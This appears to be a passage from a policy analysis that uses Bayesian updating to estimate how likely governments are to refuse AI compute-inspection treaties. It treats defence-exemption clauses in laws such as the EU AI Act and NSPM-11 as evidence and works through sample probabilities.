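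A rarer clause might appear in the laws of 60% of refusers and 20% of accepters. That would give 360 refusers and 80 accepters with the clause, so the chance of refusal would rise to 360 out of 440, or 82%.

| | Common clause | Rarer clause |
|---|---|---|
| Refusers with the clause | 98% | 60% |
| Accepters with the clause | 90% | 20% |
| Chance of refusal if the clause is present | 62% | 82% |
| Chance of refusal if the clause is absent | 23% | 43% |

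If a law imposes duties from which a government would want to exempt its armed forces, the absence of a common exemption clause would be very informative, since it lowers the chance of refusal to 23%. Japan's law imposes no such duties, so this estimate does not apply to it.

Several common clauses together could give a stronger signal than one, but only if governments wrote them independently. The exemptions in the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention, for example, should not count as two independent clauses. Five independent common clauses would raise a probability of 60% to about 70%.

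The defence exclusions in the EU AI Act, South Korea's law and Brazil's bill resemble the common clause. A government willing to open its computing clusters to inspection under a treaty would still have reason to stop civilian product regulators from overseeing its weapons.

The American power to refuse chemical weapons inspections is closer to the rarer clause. Congress wrote it specifically for international inspections, although the convention already let inspected states protect secrets through managed access. A government that intended to admit inspectors everywhere would have little use for it. But the United States joined the convention, so the clause is better evidence that a state would refuse particular inspections than that it would reject a whole treaty.

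Section 2(c) of NSPM-11 resembles the rarer clause only for treaties that would let outsiders switch off military chips. It is much weaker evidence about inspections in which inspectors would only count the chips.

The defence exclusion in the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive probably falls between the two kinds. Reports on individual sites are confidential, so a government willing to declare its military clusters might not have needed the exclusion. But the exclusion may only reflect drafting habit. If governments that would refuse to declare their clusters were one and a half times as likely to write such a clause as those that would accept, the clause would raise a 60% estimate of refusal to 69%.

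Some clauses should lower the estimated chance that a state would refuse. If 10% of states that would refuse and 30% of states that would accept had a rule like the American data-centre inventory, finding such a rule would lower that chance from 60% to 33%.
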